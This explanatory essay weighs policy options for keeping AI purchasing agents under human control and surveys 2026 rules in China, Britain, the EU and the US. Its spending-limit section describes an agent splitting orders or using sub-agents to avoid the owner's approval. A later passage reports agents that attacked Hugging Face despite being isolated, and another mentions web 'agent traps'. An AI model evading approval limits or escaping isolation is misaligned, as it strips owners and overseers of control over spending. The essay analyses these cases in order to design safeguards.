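Governments could require companies to register their AI agents, get a person's approval for purchases above a spending limit, or insure against agents' mistakes. Each rule would address only some of the ways people could lose control. Registration and spending limits look like the best place to start because they cost relatively little and make other rules easier to enforce. But neither would stop a company that supplies millions of agents from steering its users' purchases. By December 2026, China had published a national policy on agents and Britain was planning rules for agents in finance. The United States and the EU mostly relied on laws written with people in mind.

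### Registering agents

Markets already depend on official identities. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm must register with a US state to sue and be sued in its courts, and that few people would sign a contract they could not enforce. AI agents have no comparable system.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose checking the identity of a person or company, then linking it to an agent or to what the agent does. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. If an unfamiliar agent ordered springs and never paid, the spring maker could then find out whom to sue.

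The main drawback of giving agents identities is the loss of privacy. Hackers could steal the intermediary's records, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express unusual ideas. Chan and colleagues therefore don't want every agent to carry an identity. Identities are easier to justify for agents that sign supply contracts than for agents that look up medical advice.

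Registration identifies an agent's owner but doesn't settle which harms she should pay for. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation without being careless, has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by other people. If the law excused the owner for harms she could not foresee, she would have a reason to learn as little as possible about her agent. If it made her pay for them anyway, victims would get compensation, but she could do little to prevent such harms except use agents less.

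Harm may also come from many agents acting together. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest treating such a group as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. Courts would not have to identify which agent was at fault, but the group would need assets to pay compensation.

A register could also record how agents have behaved, so that trading partners could avoid agents that break contracts. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and warn that long records can drive all the business to a few agents with established reputations. Agents might also erase or falsify their records.

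Fraudsters and privacy campaigners have reasons to dislike registration, and so do companies that compete with large marketplaces. If every agent had to carry an ID, marketplaces such as Amazon could block competitors' agents more easily, unless the law limited how marketplaces used the IDs.

### Licences for particular trades

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Regulators could require special training, or let agents trade only on approved platforms. The bicycle-parts firm's bookkeeping agent might need a licence to file tax returns, while its purchasing agent could reorder screws without one.

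A provider can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, whereas a human accountant who passes an exam will know much the same things next week. A licence for an agent would therefore have to cover one version of the model or require regular retesting. Regulators would also struggle to write the test. They can assess a car by driving it, but Hadfield and Koh argue that assessing the most advanced models requires access to training data and methods that companies keep secret.

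Private certifiers could help, but they have a poor record in a similar field. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it had not certified.

Licensing also favours large providers. If a licence cost $200,000, a company with a million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, and a start-up with a thousand would pay $200. Established companies might therefore support licensing while start-ups oppose it.

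### Spending limits and human sign-off

An owner can keep large decisions for herself by requiring her approval for any order above a certain sum. Suppose the owner of the bicycle-parts firm sets the threshold at $10,000, and her agent is about to place an unusual $50,000 order for aluminium. If it splits the order into six of about $8,333 each, none of them needs her approval. The agent might do this because its goal is to get the aluminium quickly and approval takes a day, without trying to deceive her.

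| What the $10,000 limit covers | How the agent can stay below it | When the owner gets to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | Place six orders of $8,333 | Never |
| Each agent's weekly total | Have six sub-agents place one order each | Never |
| The weekly total of all linked agents | Place one order a week for six weeks | Before the second order, if it comes in the same week |

To stop the second trick, the firm needs to know that the six sub-agents come from the same agent. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that would link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The second order would then bring the linked total to $16,667 and require approval, so only the first $8,333 would have escaped the owner's control. The total must also cover every supplier and bank account, or the agent could spread its orders among them. American banks similarly add together the cash transactions a customer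 makes in one day, and must report them if the total is above $10,000.

The limit should count what the firm has promised to pay as well as what it has paid. A three-year contract for two tonnes of aluminium a month at $4,000 a tonne costs $8,000 a month, but commits the firm to paying $288,000 in total.

Limits on total spending can also disrupt routine purchases. If the firm buys $500,000 of materials a year, it spends nearly $10,000 in an average week, so a weekly limit of $10,000 would often hold up routine orders. The owner could instead allow $45,000 a month for ordinary orders from her usual suppliers and $10,000 a month for everything else. Someone other than the agent would have to decide which orders count as ordinary.

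Payment companies offer some of these controls. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards for agents that cover anything from a single purchase to a recurring budget. It also notes that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, for example by buying the wrong thing.

Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore requests for approval if they get too many. One alternative is to let AI decide when it is confident enough and refer only the other cases to a person. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which this approach worked nearly as well as the best possible arrangement. Purchasing is harder, because an agent can be confident that it has found the cheapest aluminium even though its owner cares more about something else.

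The owner can require sign-off without waiting for a law, but she may lose orders to rivals whose agents reply at once. A law requiring every firm to get sign-off above a set threshold would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones, and people could still approve things without reading them.

### Separate markets for agents

The owner can set limits because she governs all the agents in her firm. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this power when its agents deal with other companies' agents. Control then depends on rules that the companies share.

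Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose designing such markets deliberately. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. A sandbox is permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a large, highly permeable sandbox to develop by accident unless people choose otherwise.

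A separate currency could make the sandbox less permeable. Suppose the bicycle-parts firm gives its agents 5,000 credits, which they can spend on data and computing but not on steel. If a pricing error made the credits worthless, the agents would have to stop buying data, but the firm could still pay wages from its bank account.

The protection weakens as the sandbox becomes more useful. The firm eventually wants its agents to buy real springs, so people must be able to exchange credits for dollars. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, and suggest that people supervise the exchange. They also see the sandbox's permeability as a collective problem, because every firm might be safer if all agents traded only in credits, but each could gain by letting its own agents use dollars.

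Separate markets could also be fairer. For instance, a city that auctioned delivery slots to residents' agents could give every resident the same number of credits, so that wealth would not decide who got the best slots. But a better agent might still bid more cleverly, as the stronger models did in Anthropic's second-hand market.

### Halting trade

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too fast. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. The pause gives people time to work out whether something has gone wrong.

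Tomašev and colleagues want similar protection in markets for agents, but applied to particular agents or transactions. Software would watch the market and freeze any agent that behaved strangely. A second automated system could hold the payments and collect evidence, and people would judge only the most difficult or important cases. All of this would require records that nobody could alter.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channels into online services, separate from those that people use. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, a payment company could close the agents' channel while people continued to make payments. They think it may be urgent to build these channels, because agents that can operate ordinary websites well will have less reason to use them.

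Halts suit sudden crashes at a single exchange or payment company. They would not help the owner who gradually stops understanding her firm's contracts, and they would not work in markets that no single operator runs, such as steel. A false alarm might also delay the springs the bicycle-parts firm needs that afternoon, so sellers would want compensation or a quick appeal.

### Duties of loyalty

The law requires lawyers and trustees to put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. Governments could impose a similar duty on companies that supply consumer agents. Suppose a shopper asks her agent for a bicycle lamp, and the agent's provider would earn a $4 commission on a $40 lamp but nothing on an equally good $36 one. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to have the agent choose the $36 lamp, while a disclosure rule would only require the provider to tell her about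 the commission.

Regulators could test for loyalty by sending an agent the same order many times, with and without a commission, and checking whether its choices change. Disloyalty would be harder to prove in a single case, because the provider could argue that the shopper would have preferred the more expensive product.

Companies that depend on advertising or commissions would have the most to lose. Chan and colleagues doubt that providers will voluntarily let users restrict profitable activities, such as viewing advertisements. They compare this with social media companies' reluctance to let users filter out sensational posts. If commissions disappeared, some companies would start charging for agents they had offered for free.

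The duty addresses control by the companies behind the agents. It would do much less to prevent high prices, since a seller's agent that keeps prices up is serving its owner faithfully. It also would not stop outsiders from tricking a loyal agent with what Tomašev and colleagues call "agent traps", such as web pages designed to make it spend money or reveal secrets.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to insure against the harm they may cause. A similar rule for agents would help where a firm is too poor to pay for its mistakes. In the earlier example, the owner of the bicycle-parts firm saved money by skipping checks that cost $2,000 a month, because her firm could not have paid for a $300,000 mistake. If the law made her insure against the full $300,000 loss, the insurer would charge at least $3,000 a month without the checks and very little with them, so the checks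 would save her money.

This works only if the insurer knows whether she makes the checks. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often people reject an agent's actions could help insurers judge its reliability. They also discuss rollbacks, which cancel what an agent has done. If rollbacks were free, users would have less reason to be careful, so users could have to pay a premium and part of each loss to use them. Sellers may still resist rollbacks, because they could no longer be sure that an order was final.

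Insurers would have trouble with mistakes that affect many firms at once. If 10,000 firms each had an independent 1 per cent chance of making a $300,000 claim in a given month, an insurer could expect about 100 claims a month, or $30 million. If they all used the same model and a faulty update caused a mistake at every firm, the claims would come to $3 billion.

Insurance pays for losses but does not help the owner understand her business better. It would also shift some decisions to insurers, which could refuse to cover an agent unless a person approved its largest contracts.

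### Taxing AI use

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for research into a "token tax", a charge on the pieces of text that a model processes. With a 10 per cent tax, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

The proposal addresses the income people could lose if AI replaced workers, but would do much less to keep people in charge of firms. It would tax only final consumers, because taxing what businesses use could discourage investment. Someone who paid for a personal shopping agent would pay the tax, but the bicycle-parts firm would pay nothing extra if it replaced its purchasing clerk with an agent. Irwin and colleagues also compare governments that rely on AI revenue to oil states that neglect their citizens because they don't depend on their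 citizens' work. The tax could make such neglect more likely, even while it paid for benefits.

Collecting the tax would be difficult. AI companies could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing companies to check the figures. If that failed, the government could charge a standard rate or inspect the model itself. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers could avoid these checks, so a register of advanced computer chips might be necessary.

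Opponents could say that the tax would slow useful innovation, drive AI companies abroad and require a large bureaucracy. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and might do so again. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax could take effect only after AI had transformed the economy, and that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one. But they want governments to pass the law early, while those governments still have an incentive to do so.

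### What applies in late 2026

China has the broadest policy of the four jurisdictions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the guidelines that three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026. They call for clear lines between decisions only users may make, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions agents may make alone. Users must keep the final say. Agents in sensitive sectors face official filing, testing and product recalls, while low-risk ones rely mainly on self-assessment. Much of the document consists of ideas for officials to study or explore, including a platform for registering agents, so it is more a plan than a finished set of rules.

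Rules for payments have moved faster. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that China's state-backed payment association issued its first guidelines for payments by agents in August. They include a "know your agent" check, a name that echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Legislation may follow, since *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the government's 2026 plan calls for faster progress on AI laws.

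Britain has concentrated on finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which appeared in July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Agentic Finance, the FCA, and a Brave New World* (2026). Research for the review found that one in five British adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that the review recommends that financial companies know who authorised an agent and what it may do.

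In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Some companies may already need permission because their agent products may count as regulated financial services, an issue covered in November guidance (PYMNTS, *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity*, 2026).

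Older payment rules suit agents poorly. British and EU law often requires customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that an agent has no fingerprint, and suggests regulators could accept a digital token that expires and works only for a specified purpose. It also expects Britain will need to extend refunds for fraud victims to people whose agents were tricked.

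The EU's AI Act makes companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps a person haggling with a seller's agent, but two agents could still agree a contract without any person receiving the warning.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were still discussing in September who should be responsible for agents' payments. Federal law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges, but it is less clear who should pay if an agent the shopper authorised buys the wrong thing. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. Signed mandates like those in AP2 could give the bank evidence of that permission.

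### Competition between countries

A country that regulates alone may lose business, because agent providers can move. Governments with large markets are in a stronger position. Irwin and colleagues cite the EU, which passed its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition.

Countries also compete to write technical standards. China's central bank wants common rules for agent payments partly to secure global influence, according to Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026). If American and Chinese agents used incompatible systems for identity and permissions, a supplier that sold to both countries might have to register twice, and a limit on linked agents could fail to cover those on the other system.

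Geopolitechs describes a disagreement about how much regulation can achieve. Many American experts worry that agents will find ways around limits on their resources. Many Chinese experts reply that people can always cap an agent's computing power and credit or shut it down. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against this, since they were supposed to be isolated from one another. But a limit that a bank enforces is harder to evade than one that depends on the agent's own software.

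### The case for waiting

Regulation can prevent trades that would have helped both sides. In the earlier example, agents made it $5 cheaper for the bicycle-parts firm to buy a batch of bolts than to make it. If identity checks added $10 to the order, buying would cost $5 more than making, and the firm would go back to making the bolts. Even a small charge would prevent a one-cent data purchase.

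Early rules may also protect the wrong companies or address the wrong problem. Hadfield and Koh argue that governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate advanced AI. The agents that ran real shops in 2026 mostly lost money under close supervision, so strict limits on them would have prevented little harm.

Waiting is also risky, because firms may build their operations around agents and then resist any rule that slows them down. In the meantime, Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials of agents that manage, for example, a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. These would reveal practical problems cheaply, but a small trial might miss crashes that happen only when millions of agents react to one another.

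Some rules need less evidence than others. Governments could begin by requiring records of who authorised large transactions, which would be useful whatever agents turn out to do, and leave licences and taxes until the problems are clearer. The table compares how much each proposal could help with the three ways people might lose control.

| Proposal | Handing over decisions inside firms | Agents controlling markets | Businesses with no human in charge |
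|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and records | Some help: links sub-agents to their owner | Some help, but platforms could use IDs to exclude rivals | Strong, if trading partners must check the register |
| Licences | Some help in regulated trades | Some help, but favours large providers | Strong, if a licence requires a responsible person |
| Spending limits and sign-off | Strong, if limits cover totals and people read what they approve | Little | Some help, if banks enforce them |
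| Separate agent markets | Little | Strong against crashes that spread, but hard to keep separate | Some help: restricts what such a business can buy |
| Trading halts | Little | Strong against sudden crashes, weak against lasting high prices | Some help: can freeze its payments |
| Duty of loyalty | Some help, if it covers agents that firms rent | Strong against biased shopping agents | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Some help: rewards careful checking | Little | Some help: an insurer can demand human supervision |
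| Token tax | Little, because business use is exempt | Little | Little, though it could raise money for people who lose income |
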